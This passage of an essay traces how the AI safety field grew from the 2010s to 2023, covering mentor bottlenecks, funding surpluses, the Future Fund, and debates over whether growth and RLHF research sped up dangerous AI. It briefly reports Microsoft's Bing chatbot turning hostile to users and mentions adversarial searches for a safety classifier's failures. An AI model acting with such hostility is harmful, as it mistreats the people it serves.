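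Some channels also remove the detail from complicated ideas before even the first person hears them. Vaughan's example was earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. The full argument, which considers who would otherwise have taken the job and what else the donor could do well, had filled a 15-page philosophy paper and a 100-page master's thesis. Newspapers turned it into headlines such as "Join Wall Street. Save the world."

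Vaughan judged a channel by how many ideas it can carry, in how much depth, how much feedback it allows and whether the setting helps people change their minds. A political argument on Twitter fails on all four, while a long personal conversation or a several-day conference does well.

If Cotton-Barratt's model of movement growth is right, a misleading article could do lasting harm by making more people aware of the movement without making them more favourable to it. Vaughan also considered a slower danger, that the movement's ideas would weaken until they differed little from ordinary opinion, but he was unsure whether this was serious.

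The model does not specify how much reach is worth giving up. Suppose 1% of an article's 10,000 readers understand it, while 80% of the 100 people at a conference understand what they hear. The article then informs 100 people and the conference 80, so the case for the conference depends on how much harm the other 9,900 readers do, or how much harder they become to persuade later. Vaughan gave no estimate of either. CEA nevertheless became sceptical of mass media, and *Why we're getting the Fidelity Model wrong*, a later reply by a social media campaigner, calls the model widely referenced within EA.

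Vaughan was writing about effective altruism as a whole, but AI safety had the same problem with headlines about killer robots. When FLI announced its grants in the week that a new *Terminator* film opened, its president, Max Tegmark, complained that such stories distracted people from the real issues. The closed meeting in Puerto Rico was a high-fidelity channel by Vaughan's standard, and the open letter that came out of it was a much lower-fidelity one.

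### What the talent surveys measured

Surveys of EA leaders seemed to support faster recruitment. In 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), leaders rated from 0 to 4 how much a lack of talent or funding held their organisations back. The averages were 2.5 for talent and 1.2 for funding. They rose to 2.8 and 1.5 in 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018).

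In 2017, the leaders also estimated how much money their organisations would have needed to accept losing a typical recent hire for three years. The median was $250,000 for a junior hire and $1 million for a senior one. On average, the leaders expected their organisations to do 49% more good with twice as many applicants of the same quality, but only 28% more with twice the funding (both averages give larger organisations more weight).

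Many readers took "talent-constrained" to mean that any talented person could find work. According to *The career and the community* (2019), recent graduates without much work experience failed to get jobs at EA organisations and became disillusioned. In April 2019, 80,000 Hours added a note to both surveys, saying that the phrase had caused confusion and that talking about specific skills was more useful.

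In the 2017 and 2018 surveys, each leader could name up to six kinds of talent that the movement would need more of over the next five years. Fourteen leaders chose expertise in ML or AI in 2017, and 19 did in 2018. Government and policy experts were chosen by 23 leaders in each year. Nobody in either year chose people who were extremely enthusiastic about existential risk.

The prices were also misleading because they applied to people whom the organisation had already selected and trained, so they overstated the value of the next applicant. In 2018, half the leaders would have given up two suitable hires two years later to keep their latest one. For them, a hire now was worth at least 41% more than a hire a year later (the square root of 2 is about 1.41). Leaders who value immediate hires that much more than later ones will prefer to recruit experienced people and leave the training to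 others.

The surveys are weak evidence about AI safety in particular. They covered 38 people in 2017 and 37 in 2018, including staff of animal charities and global health organisations, and 80,000 Hours suspected that many respondents had answered quickly. Most of the jobs in question were also at EA organisations. *Think twice before talking about talent gaps* pointed out that universities, policy organisations and companies could absorb far more people.

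Open Philanthropy also relied on universities for supervision, but on a small scale. Its AI Fellows programme paid for doctoral study in machine learning. The fellows had university supervisors, so the programme took little time from the few specialists in AI safety. It chose seven fellows from more than 180 applicants in 2018 and eight from more than 175 in 2019. About 4% of applicants succeeded, compared with about 12% in FLI's first round.

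### How mentors limit growth

The mentor bottleneck occurs when a field has too few experienced supervisors to train more newcomers. MIRI faced it in 2015, when its research team had three people. It planned six workshops and a summer fellowship to find more people who could do its kind of research, and by July two new researchers had agreed to start. "The question now is: how quickly can we grow?" Soares asked. His answer was mainly about funding.

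A simple model shows why funding may not be enough. Let *M*(*t*) be the number of mentors at time *t*. Suppose that each mentor produces *k* lasting researchers a year, and that each of those can mentor others after a wait of *w* years. The number of mentors then grows at the rate

d*M*/d*t* = *k* × *M*(*t* − *w*)

If growth is steady, *M* is proportional to e^(*rt*), and *r* must satisfy *r* = *k* × e^(−*rw*). If each mentor produces one lasting researcher a year (*k* = 1) and the wait is three years (*w* = 3), *r* is 0.35 and the field can grow by about 42% a year. If the wait is one year, *r* is 0.57 and the field can grow by about 76% a year.

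| Lasting researchers per mentor | Growth per year, three-year wait | Growth per year, one-year wait |
|---|---|---|
| One every three years | 21% | 29% |
| One every two years | 27% | 42% |
| One a year | 42% | 76% |
| Two a year | 61% | 135% |

These rates assume that people start throughout the year. If everyone starts on the same day each year, the rates for one researcher a year become 47% and 100%.

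A field that starts with no trainees takes time to reach these rates. If newcomers must wait three years before mentoring, five mentors, roughly the number alignment had in 2014, become 15 after five years and about 80 after ten. With a one-year wait, they become 54 after five years and about 930 after ten. Learning to mentor sooner can therefore matter as much as having more money. Cutting the wait from three years to one raises steady growth about as much as doubling each mentor's output from one researcher every two years to one a year.

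The top left figure in the table, 21%, is also the growth rate of McAleese's fitted curve for technical researchers. A field would grow at about that rate if each mentor trained one researcher every three years who stayed in the field. An ordinary amount of supervision is therefore enough to explain slow growth, without any reluctance to recruit. A shortage of jobs or grants could produce the same rate, so the match does not prove that mentors were the limit.

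Mentors can take on more trainees, but *k* counts only those who stay and do useful work. A mentor with four trainees, only one of whom lasts, adds no more to the field than a mentor whose single trainee lasts, and the other three are left disappointed. Larger classes increase growth only if the share who last doesn't fall enough to cancel out the extra trainees.

FHI, which employed some of the field's best-known thinkers, chose to give a few people close attention. Bostrom told Ough that he thought of his staff as jewels, each deserving its own setting. He did not make them teach, and pressed them less and less to publish in traditional ways. Some did very well. Jan Leike later helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers of large language models use to train their systems on people's judgements. Such successes are evidence of what selection can achieve, but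 not of what the people FHI turned away would have done.

The quickest way to get more mentors was to persuade established ML professors to supervise safety research, as FLI's grants and *Concrete Problems* encouraged them to do. Under the fidelity model, the drawback was that a professor who came to the subject through speech recognition might train excellent researchers without passing on the concerns that had led Bostrom or MIRI to start the field.

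In November 2018, by contrast, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its new research private unless it specifically decided to publish. He worried that some results could help people build dangerous AI sooner, and he wanted researchers to be able to pursue an idea without considering whether it was safe to publish. This secrecy worsened the shortage of mentors, because outsiders could not learn from unpublished research. MIRI had to bring people in and trust them with its newest work in order to teach it, which gave it more reason to be as selective as Muehlhauser had proposed in 2012.

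## 2020 to November 2022: calls to scale up while money was plentiful

MIRI's decision to keep its research private left people with one fewer way to learn about AI safety, but several larger ones appeared over the next four years. The money committed to effective altruism also grew several times over. By 2022, some of the movement's leaders worried more about spending too slowly than about growing too fast.

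### Experiments and new courses

In mid-2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write passable prose and simple code. People who worried about very capable AI had relied heavily on theory and small artificial environments, and they could now try some of their ideas on a fairly general system. Redwood Research, founded in 2021, took a model that continued short stories and trained a second model to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. Contractors then searched for injuries that the second model missed, and Redwood trained it further on those failures. A good engineer could contribute to work like this without first having a new theory of alignment.

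Three programmes from this period prepared people for such work. In 2021, EA Cambridge, a local effective altruism group, began running AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online course in which small groups met each week to discuss set readings. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Richard Ngo, who designed the curriculum, wrote that October that the latest round had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators.

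Redwood's bootcamp taught practical machine learning. It first ran for three weeks in Berkeley in January 2022, with about 20 places planned and all expenses paid. It ran again that August. SERI MATS, run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, offered research supervision. Its pilot in the winter of 2021 to 2022 had about five scholars and one mentor, Evan Hubinger of MIRI. The summer cohort had roughly 30 scholars and several mentors.

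The reading course could grow fastest because a facilitator only had to know the material and lead a discussion. A research mentor had to judge whether a new idea was good, which far fewer people could do. A larger course therefore produced more applicants for supervised research but not many more supervisors.

### More money than people to use it

In 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Benjamin Todd compared the movement's money with its membership. He estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion, including $22.5 billion from Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and $16.5 billion from the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had not existed in 2015. Committed money had grown by about 37% a year since 2015. The movement had about 7,400 active members, and membership had grown by only 10% to 20% a year from 2018 to 2020.

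Todd called the result a funding overhang, meaning that donors had more money than the movement's members could put to good use. He illustrated it with deliberately rough numbers, assuming that donors spend 2% of their capital each year, which they could do indefinitely, and employ 30% of the members at $100,000 each. The table gives his two cases and adds a third, in which the FTX founders' $16.5 billion disappears.

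| | 2015 | 2021 | 2021 without FTX money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed money | $10 billion | $50 billion | $33.5 billion |
| Members | 2,500 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Sustainable spending per year | $200 million | $1,000 million | $670 million |
| Cost of employing 30% of members | $75 million | $225 million | $225 million |
| Surplus per year | $125 million | $775 million | $445 million |

Donors would have had to employ 10,000 people, more than the movement had, to spend the whole $1 billion on salaries at this rate. Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value, but on his assumptions, even losing all of it would have left a surplus more than three times as large as in 2015. The argument from surplus money did not depend entirely on FTX, although the speed of the spending that followed did.

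Todd saw the surplus mainly in work on the long-term future and in building the movement itself, and was less sure that one existed in global health. Money was particularly hard to use in AI safety, because the field had no established community of specialists to fund. Biosecurity already had one, so donors could fund progress there without waiting for the movement to train its own people.

Todd thought the movement most needed people who could think of large projects, run them or judge which ones deserved money. He would typically have preferred one more person suited to this work to a donor giving $3 million a year, and often to one giving $10 million. The comparison is often taken as a case for recruiting more people in general, but he made it about people with these skills.

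Todd estimated from listings on the 80,000 Hours job board that about 240 supporting jobs a year were opening in the areas it recommended most, while perhaps 1,000 early-career members wanted such work. He wrote that there was too little mentorship and that the number of junior jobs depended on how many leaders there were to create them. Recruiting another thousand graduates would have used little of the surplus money unless some soon became leaders.

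Todd still favoured more outreach. Around 2017 the movement had shifted from finding new people to placing those it already had, and he thought it would eventually run out of moderately interested members to draw on. Only about 10% of American graduates had heard of effective altruism, and he thought the movement could grow from about 5,000 committed people to 50,000, given enough time. Impressions of newer members' ability were split between "similar to the past" and "a bit lower", so he expected a small decline on average.

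In his talk *The growth of effective altruism* that October, Todd (2021) argued that the movement should respond to its growth by being more ambitious. The following year he rejected the idea that AI safety was saturated. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* reports that he counted about ten safety groups with about ten researchers each, up from 30 people in 2017, which is growth of about 27% a year. He compared this with more than 100,000 people working to make AI more capable. That ratio of a thousand to one doesn't measure whether the field had enough supervisors for new recruits.

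### The Future Fund and the case for ambition

The FTX founders' money began to reach the field on a large scale in February 2022, when their foundation launched the Future Fund. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion, for work on AI, pandemics and other issues affecting the long-term future. It made grants itself and also gave budgets to outside "regrantors", who could fund projects on their own judgement.

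By the end of June the fund had committed about $132 million in 262 grants and investments, according to its update. By September the total was about $160 million, only part of it for AI. When FTX collapsed in November, the fund had passed its minimum but was still far from the upper figure, and some of the committed money never arrived.

In May 2022, William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded effective altruism and advised the Future Fund, set out the reasons for spending faster in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation* (MacAskill, 2022). He recalled the Centre for Effective Altruism's first office in 2013, an estate agent's basement where about a dozen people lived on baguettes and hummus. By 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX, had an estimated $24 billion and intended to give away essentially all of it.

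MacAskill wrote that the movement could fail by spending badly and doing harm, or by spending too little and missing the chance to do a great deal of good. He thought the second failure more likely, partly because people criticise organisations that make mistakes but rarely criticise anyone for failing to found one. He advocated "judicious ambition".

He also said that donors would have to give away about $2 billion a year just to spend the return on their capital. If the Future Fund gave $300 million in 2022, that would be $1.2 billion less than the return on the fortunes of Bankman-Fried and his co-founder Gary Wang alone. Areas such as AI safety had few organisations able to use such sums, so someone would have to create more.

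Two of his calculations explain why he was willing to accept a lot of waste:

- Suppose a donor makes 100 grants of $100,000 and 99 achieve nothing. The last one reveals a project that can absorb $100 million and do 20% more good per dollar than the donor's next best option. The donor has spent $10 million and gained the equivalent of $20 million.
- Suppose a student retreat costs $200 per person. If it gives each student more than one chance in 500,000 of going on to donate $100 million, it pays for itself, because $100 million divided by 500,000 is $200.

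The first calculation is a good argument for small trials, provided that donors can recognise the one success. The second is weaker because it measures a recruit's value in future donations. Extra money is worth less when there is nobody to use it, and by MacAskill's own account the movement could not spend what it already had. He also set aside the risk of harm for this part of the argument, although his critics worried about harm most.

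MacAskill estimated that effective altruism had raised more than $30 billion by spending about $200 million on its own growth, a return of 150 to 1. Without Bankman-Fried's $24 billion, the return would have been about 30 to 1. In both cases, most of the money raised was wealth that donors had promised to give away but still held in shares or cryptocurrency. MacAskill acknowledged that FTX might crash, but he did not think its success was a fluke.

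### Growth through mainstream machine learning

In the same month Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside proposed a different way to grow, which they called Pragmatic AI Safety. They wanted to recruit from the machine-learning profession, which was far larger than effective altruism. Hendrycks was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley and founded the Center for AI Safety that year, and Woodside was an undergraduate at Yale.

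Hendrycks went through the papers at NeurIPS 2021, one of the main machine learning conferences, and judged that about 2% of several thousand concerned safety. He and Woodside thought safety should probably make up more than 30% of the whole profession's research. If safety's share grew by 30% a year, it would take about ten years to reach 30%.

They argued that the safety research of the time could not absorb so many people. Much of it was theoretical and had no agreed questions, so newcomers did not know where to start. Some of the experimental work was dangerous because it also made AI systems more capable in general. A small group of cautious researchers might manage that danger, but a large profession with ordinary career incentives would not.

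They proposed turning long-term worries into small, well-defined problems with automatic measures of success, which is how machine learning usually makes progress. ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, had given thousands of people a common test of image recognition, and a good test of honesty or robustness might do the same for safety. They also proposed asking researchers to show by measurement that their methods improved safety without also improving general capabilities.

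This second requirement would serve part of the purpose Bostrom had intended for careful recruitment. If a measurement can show that a result is safe to publish, the motives of the person who produced it matter less. But Hendrycks and Woodside still thought motives mattered. They warned that research with an indirect connection to catastrophe could lose that connection, and they wanted people who cared about existential risk to keep checking that the work was still relevant.

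They also doubted that money could recruit the best people. Leading researchers had often chosen universities over much better-paid jobs, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun kept academic posts while working for Google and Meta. Such researchers wanted interesting problems and were unlikely to respect complaints about their work from critics who had contributed little themselves. Funding would still help if it paid for workshops, prizes and students, and a doctoral student cost only about $100,000 a year.

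The investment would also last. Deep learning had made most earlier techniques obsolete, so a safety method from the late 2000s would probably have been useless by 2022. But researchers recruited then could have become professors and trained students. This resembles Ord's argument for early growth, but Ord worried about not knowing which danger to prepare for, while Hendrycks and Woodside worried about methods going out of date.

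In their data on 26,381 researchers who had led a paper at a major conference between 2016 and 2020, the top 1% received 35.5% of the citations to the papers the group had led. If citations are a rough measure of influence, recruiting a few exceptional researchers matters more than the total number recruited.

Finding them early is difficult. Hendrycks and Woodside took researchers who first led a conference paper in 2015 and compared citations to their papers from the next two years with citations to their papers from the three years after that. The correlation was 0.55 on a logarithmic scale, so the earlier record accounted for about 30% (0.55²) of the variation in the later one. The earlier record is useful, but it exists only once someone has begun to publish. This supports letting many people try research and selecting among them afterwards, which requires a lot of supervision.

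Readers disagreed with parts of the proposal. One welcomed the series but questioned its reliance on long track records, because the field needed many new people and could not wait decades for their reputations to form. Another objected to the comparison with an investment portfolio, arguing that investors accept lower returns to reduce the risk of large losses, whereas people trying to prevent extinction should reduce its probability as much as possible. This reader added that safety was so small compared with machine learning as a whole that it was unclear when extra researchers would start to contribute less each.

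### What generous funding might attract

Many of the objections to fast spending came from people who supported most of it. Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, called the new money "brilliant news" and thought most of the flights, dinners and retreats were probably worth their cost. But he had recently spent more time answering complaints about spending than any of the usual objections to effective altruism. Some of these complaints came from committed members and from a student who might otherwise have become more involved.

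Rosenfeld also worried that the money could cloud people's judgement. Joining effective altruism had once meant giving money away and facing some social disapproval, so most people who joined had thought hard about the arguments. In 2022 a first-year student who started a suitable university group could receive pay, travel and free meals. The student was expected to promote longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority, and had little incentive to look for its faults. Rosenfeld had met several organisers who were unconvinced but went along for the money. He had also heard people talk, possibly in jest, about pretending to be effective altruists for a free trip.

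Funding could discourage criticism even when nobody was dishonest. Someone who depends on a grant may feel disloyal or hypocritical criticising the people who provide it. If many members stop testing the movement's ideas, its direction depends on whether a few grantmakers happen to be right. The problem is particularly serious for work on the distant future, where mistakes take a long time to show.

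Some readers replied with contrary experiences. One had been put off by the movement's earlier frugality because it seemed to show that members did not take their own calculations seriously. Another, who hired people, said candidates asked why such important work did not pay far above the market rate more often than they asked why it paid so much. Accepting low pay had been a sign of commitment that was hard to fake, but low pay also kept out people with families or debts.

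A month later MacAskill answered several of these worries. He agreed that luxury could repel sincere people, particularly on university campuses, and wanted the movement to avoid it. He favoured more varied sources of money, such as the Future Fund's regrantors, to protect independent thinking. He also said standards remained high, since the fund had rejected over 95% of applications in its recent open call, and that funders would let many unsuccessful projects end after their first grant.

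A commenter replied that he had missed the largest danger. As the movement became rich, it would attract people who pretended to share its aims to get its money, and nobody would be able to tell them from sincere newcomers. The commenter predicted that within five years, someone's full-time job might be to work out how to win over a particular leader. A high rejection rate is poor protection against such a person, who will have studied what funders want to hear.

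For example, suppose that one applicant in ten would do useful work, and that a funder accepts 80% of those applicants and 5% of the others. About 64% of the grants then go to useful applicants. If plentiful funding doubles the number of other applicants, that share falls to 47%. If those applicants also learn to imitate the useful ones, so that the funder accepts 10% of them, it falls to 31%. The funder still rejects about 86% of all applicants then, so a funder can have a low acceptance rate and still make mostly poor choices.

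Todd had identified grantmakers as among the movement's scarcest people, which strengthens this objection. Faster spending made more work for the few people who could judge applications, just as faster recruitment made more work for mentors. MacAskill's proposal to try things and evaluate them later reduces that work at first, but somebody still has to evaluate the results, and experts in AI safety disagreed about which results were good.

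### Whether accomplished outsiders could do the work

Eliezer Yudkowsky centred his objection on this disagreement. In *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), a list of reasons he expected advanced AI to kill everyone, he argued that paying acknowledged geniuses from other fields $5 million each would not produce great alignment research.

He gave several reasons. These people had proved themselves in subjects where good results can quickly be told from bad ones, and they might do much worse without that feedback. They probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties lay. They could not tell good alignment work from bad, and neither could the funders unless he checked everything for them, which he did not have the stamina to do. He conceded that very talented people had better odds than a random stranger, especially if they were young, genuinely interested and had done the reading. He saw somewhat more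 hope in a credible promise to pay large sums for good work once it was done.

In the example above, Yudkowsky's claim implies that the funder accepts useful and useless applicants at the same rate. One grant in ten then goes to a useful person, the same share as among the applicants, and spending more time on selection doesn't raise it. A larger budget would still buy more useful work in total, as long as the other grants did no harm. Yudkowsky thought they did a kind of harm, because a field full of plausible but irrelevant results makes it harder to see that the main problem remains unsolved.

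Hendrycks and Woodside had published weeks earlier, but they agreed with part of his argument. They too thought that money rarely attracts the best researchers. They had also observed that most leaders in older kinds of machine learning did not remain leaders after the change to deep learning, and concluded that people from more distant fields were even less likely to succeed. Neither side would have expected much from hiring famous mathematicians and letting them work without guidance.

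They disagreed about whether safety can be divided into problems with measurable answers. If it can, ordinary researchers can make progress without understanding the whole danger, and more researchers will make more progress. Yudkowsky believed that the most important problems appear only when an AI is capable enough to kill everyone, so a method can pass every earlier test and still fail at that point. On that view, success on a benchmark is weak evidence, and the field needs the very few people who can find the flaw in a plan by reasoning alone.

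The evidence available in 2022 could not settle this question. A good test makes a problem easier for many people to work on, but it does not guarantee a solution. Machine learning had an excellent record on problems with clear measures, and doubters had underestimated it many times. Yet Hendrycks and Woodside reported fairly slow progress on adversarial robustness, a model's resistance to inputs designed to fool it, even though that problem had a clear measure and researchers dedicated to it.

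Views on what the surplus money could achieve depended on beliefs about who could do the research. MacAskill saw it as a chance to create new organisations, while Hendrycks and Woodside thought it could pay for prizes and students in an established profession. Yudkowsky thought that the people he needed were too rare to find even with a larger recruitment budget, and that the people spending the budget would not recognise them.

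## November 2022 to 2023: the argument that growth had done harm

Advocates of faster spending lost much of their funding in November 2022. The staff of the Future Fund resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day because it could not return its customers' deposits. People whose projects had relied on the fund had to compete for grants from Open Philanthropy and a few smaller donors. A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

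The collapse also made people doubt how well they could judge one another. Ben Pace of Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong, wrote that Bankman-Fried had earned his good name through more than donations, since he had also spent years around effective altruism, held sophisticated ethical views and persuaded respected members to work with him. Pace was commenting under *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (Habryka and Pace, 2023), which explained why he and Oliver Habryka, Lightcone's head, were closing their shared workspace in Berkeley. Pace expected that if the offices had existed five years earlier, Bankman-Fried could have worked there just by asking.

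### The Lightcone Offices

Lightcone opened the offices in August 2021 for people working on existential risk, effective altruism and related projects. About 500 to 600 people used them, including guests. Lightcone spent about $110,000 a month: $70,000 on rent, $35,000 on food and drink, and $5,000 on contractors. The rent was about one and a half times what it needed to be, because Lightcone had started quickly in a flexible office and stayed there while it looked for a permanent one. Three organisations had their main office in the building, and trainees from SERI MATS also worked there.

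On 26 January 2023 Pace announced that the offices would close after 24 March. He didn't think cost was a major factor, and he expected that Open Philanthropy would have kept funding them. The main reason was that Habryka had lost confidence in the people and projects the offices supported. Habryka had assumed that the community was roughly on track to solve important problems, so helping it would help the world. He now thought there was a substantial chance that it was doing harm, and he could no longer justify work that would "pretty indiscriminately grow and accelerate the things around us".

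This view predated FTX's collapse, which strengthened it. Habryka wrote his longest list of reasons in October 2022, when FTX still looked sound. In the same list, he wrote that people who feel alienated as their surroundings become more professional often invent elaborate reasons for preferring the old ways, and he thought this explained a good part of his gloom. This admission makes evidence from other people more important, though it doesn't refute any of his reasons.

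In the earlier comparison of 20% and 40% growth without a ceiling, slower growth was better only if the extra people did more harm than good. Habryka and Pace gave reasons to think that some of them did. Their complaints combine three claims that need different evidence and different remedies: growth speeds up dangerous AI, it damages the field's judgement, and it wastes effort. A funder can reduce waste by choosing people more carefully, but a very able researcher may speed up dangerous AI more than a mediocre one.

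Several commenters asked what any of this had to do with an office. One, who did field-building in France, wanted present-day examples of harm, since OpenAI had been founded more than seven years earlier. Habryka named FTX, which had collapsed within the previous six months, and the race between OpenAI and Anthropic. He said a large part of the offices' effect had been to lead people to work at those two companies. The commenter replied that Lightcone could simply have stopped doing that. Pace answered that he had tried to serve the whole community and had often welcomed people whose work did not excite him. He compared himself to someone in a well-run department of a company that cheats its customers elsewhere.

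Another commenter understood that the organisations in the building had raised money from the same funders for a new office within a few weeks. If so, the closure ended Lightcone's part in the growth but probably had little effect on the field's size.

### Speeding up dangerous AI

Habryka believed that ideas about AI safety, and the communities that spread them, had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He leaned towards thinking the world would be better without the three companies, but was unsure. He was especially uneasy about Anthropic, whose plan he summarised as building powerful AI to have influence when it becomes dangerous. The plan depends on trusting the company's leaders, and he felt only slightly better able to judge their character than he had been with FTX's leaders.

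It is fairly easy to establish that someone helped found a company, but much harder to estimate how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive as a result, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. The commenters' guesses varied widely. One thought the field had brought the date forward by about five years in expectation. Another put the chance that it had done so by more than a decade at 3%. A third argued that even a ten-year head start would bring the date forward by less than four years, because computer chips would have kept improving anyway and latecomers would have caught up quickly. This commenter also thought that without the head start, the leading companies would have cared even less about safety.

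The dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produced more exact estimates. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Safety researchers worked on the method because it can teach a system goals that nobody knows how to write down. It also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use. In October 2022 Habryka worried that RLHF would attract investment and make unsafe systems look safe. On 30 November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF, and Habryka came to believe that ChatGPT had set off a race between Microsoft and Google.

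On 25 January 2023, the day before Pace's announcement, Paul Christiano (2023) published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, defending the work he had done on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. Before that work, he wrote, most researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took little interest in what might go wrong if the method worked. He argued that building a basic version let people study its failures and supplied parts for more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

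Christiano gave several reasons to doubt that the work had sped up AI much. Safety researchers were a small share of the people advancing AI and were not trying to make it more powerful. Other people would have developed RLHF once it became commercially useful, or used cruder methods that worked nearly as well. Avoiding RLHF might also have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with a more abrupt jump in investment when they realized how capable it was.

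In a footnote he added long after the post, Christiano guessed that he was among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI in those years, but not in the top ten. He estimated his effect at a few tenths of a percent, or perhaps a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.2% to 0.4% of four years is three to six days.

Habryka replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI development as about $10 billion of investment. Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try. He argued that most people had not noticed how much language models had improved since 2020, and that they would have found out soon anyway.

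Part of this disagreement was a misunderstanding. Habryka was comparing his $10 billion with all AI spending in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion, and Christiano was willing to accept the resulting increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought very capable AI one to four weeks closer. Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks, because he expected more of the new money to go directly into general AI and gave some weight to a much larger effect on competition. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks.

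Neither man had a clean test of how much RLHF had contributed. The closest comparison was between two earlier OpenAI models. One, trained to imitate highly rated answers, had been available since at least March 2022, while the other, trained with RLHF, came out days before ChatGPT. Users disagreed about how much better the second was, and OpenAI might have changed other things too. In February 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that became hostile to some users. Outsiders guessed that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF to train it, and if they were right, Habryka thought, the hostility was a sign of what happens to a product without RLHF. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

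They also disagreed about who would have done the work instead. Christiano named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Habryka was not persuaded, because he thought Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. If one person in a field would have replaced another, neither made much difference alone, but the field as a whole may have made a difference.

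Even Habryka's highest estimate, sixteen weeks, would be the effect of a single product from one leading company. Most people who entered the field in 2021 or 2022 were nowhere near being able to have such an effect. This evidence supports caution about where experienced researchers work and what they help to build. It is evidence against growth in general only to the extent that growth supplies leading companies with staff, as Habryka said the offices had done.

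*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* claims more broadly that most research that helps people direct AI probably also helps them make it more capable. If so, researchers can't avoid the harm just by changing employers, and the harm could increase as the field grows. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo has the same worry about Resolution's plan to automate alignment research, because a system that can do such research would be very similar to one that makes AI more powerful.

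### Damage to the field's judgement

Habryka also thought that a large share of people in alignment research were mainly trying to make the subject look legitimate, for example by persuading a company's managers that the problem is real or by turning alignment into an ordinary academic subject. He considered this reasonable for some people. But if most of a field does it, its members begin to judge research by the impression it will make, and may stop asking whether it is true or useful.

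One commenter gave *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* as an example of work that connected AI risk to topics machine learning researchers already respected. The commenter thought such efforts had backfired because they avoided the possibility that AI kills everyone, which made it easier for companies to claim that they cared about alignment. The commenter was in effect arguing that this harm outweighed the benefit of the paper's wider audience.

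Habryka thought that about 70% of people and funding went to work aimed at legitimacy, while another commenter guessed 10% to 20%. Their estimates may differ partly because they counted different people. Habryka had helped award grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for many doctorates, and he may have included recipients who had not yet produced any safety research.

DeepMind was the one case where someone with inside knowledge could check the claim. Habryka had put all of its safety work in this group, partly because of what he remembered hearing from Rohin Shah, a researcher there. Shah replied that such work took up about 10% of the effort of DeepMind's two alignment teams, and that the share had been about 20% while he was collecting examples of systems that learn the wrong goal. He suspected that Habryka had taken a remark about this one project as a description of both teams,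 and Habryka agreed that this was the most likely explanation. Shah's figure measures effort, and he thought the share of motivation, if anyone could measure it, would be between 10% and 50%. Even so, his account made Habryka's claim much weaker.

His evidence about the community's culture was more direct. Several influential people had asked him to remove or restrict discussions on LessWrong, including one about whether OpenAI took alignment seriously, and none had first tried to argue against what they wanted removed. He had also felt pressure to keep interesting but slightly awkward people out of the offices, and later thought that giving in was probably a terrible mistake. Researchers told him they thought more clearly away from Berkeley, though he did not know whether their work had improved.

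Pace found that newcomers' motives had become hard to read. One interviewee often could not tell whether a newcomer was interested in some research or trying to learn what the community rewarded, because both kinds asked similar questions. Pace also remembered someone working on a project to find "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano". When he asked which of Yudkowsky's qualities they wanted, the person admitted to knowing little about Yudkowsky and said that a colleague often used the phrase. Eight months earlier, a commenter on MacAskill's essay had predicted that money would attract people who imitated the movement's aims.

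In the last year of Lightcone's offices, Pace invited people largely because they were in good standing, which could mean that their research was widely read or that they had major funding from Open Philanthropy or FTX. Admission then gave them more standing. If a funder had misjudged someone, Lightcone was likely to repeat the error, and others could take its invitation as independent confirmation.

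These accounts are first-hand, but they describe one social scene and come from two men who were unhappy with it. Neither had a comparable record from before the boom, so their stories can't show how much had changed. FTX is the strongest case of bad judgement, but it is better evidence against relying on reputation than against letting in new people. Bankman-Fried had been around the community for years before the rapid growth of 2021, and respected members vouched for him.

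In September 2023, in *Navigating an ecosystem that might or might not be bad for the world*, Habryka wrote that his thinking had changed a lot since the closure. He still had a "deep sense" that the community would do much that made the world worse. Meanwhile, Lightcone kept investing in physical space by renovating a run-down hotel in Berkeley, which became Lighthaven, a venue for conferences and retreats.

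### Wasted effort

Pace objected to the offices partly because they spent too much on people before getting to know them. Many SERI MATS trainees stayed for two and a half months. He would have preferred to meet them at a four-day workshop, think through problems with them and then choose a smaller number for further investment. Only a few trainees had written great posts on LessWrong, and he guessed that much stricter selection could save a lot of the money and keep 80% of the value. He imagined replacing the offices with something like a continuous festival of workshops and retreats for different audiences, perhaps with a small office for independent researchers.

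A short workshop costs little, but its organizers have to predict who will do good research. In Hendrycks and Woodside's data, even two years of citations only moderately predicted a researcher's later record. Four days would probably reveal less about research ability, although they might reveal more about curiosity and honesty. Pace's plan would also have denied most trainees a benefit of the offices, where one trainee reported learning more than three times as fast as in a place without other alignment researchers.

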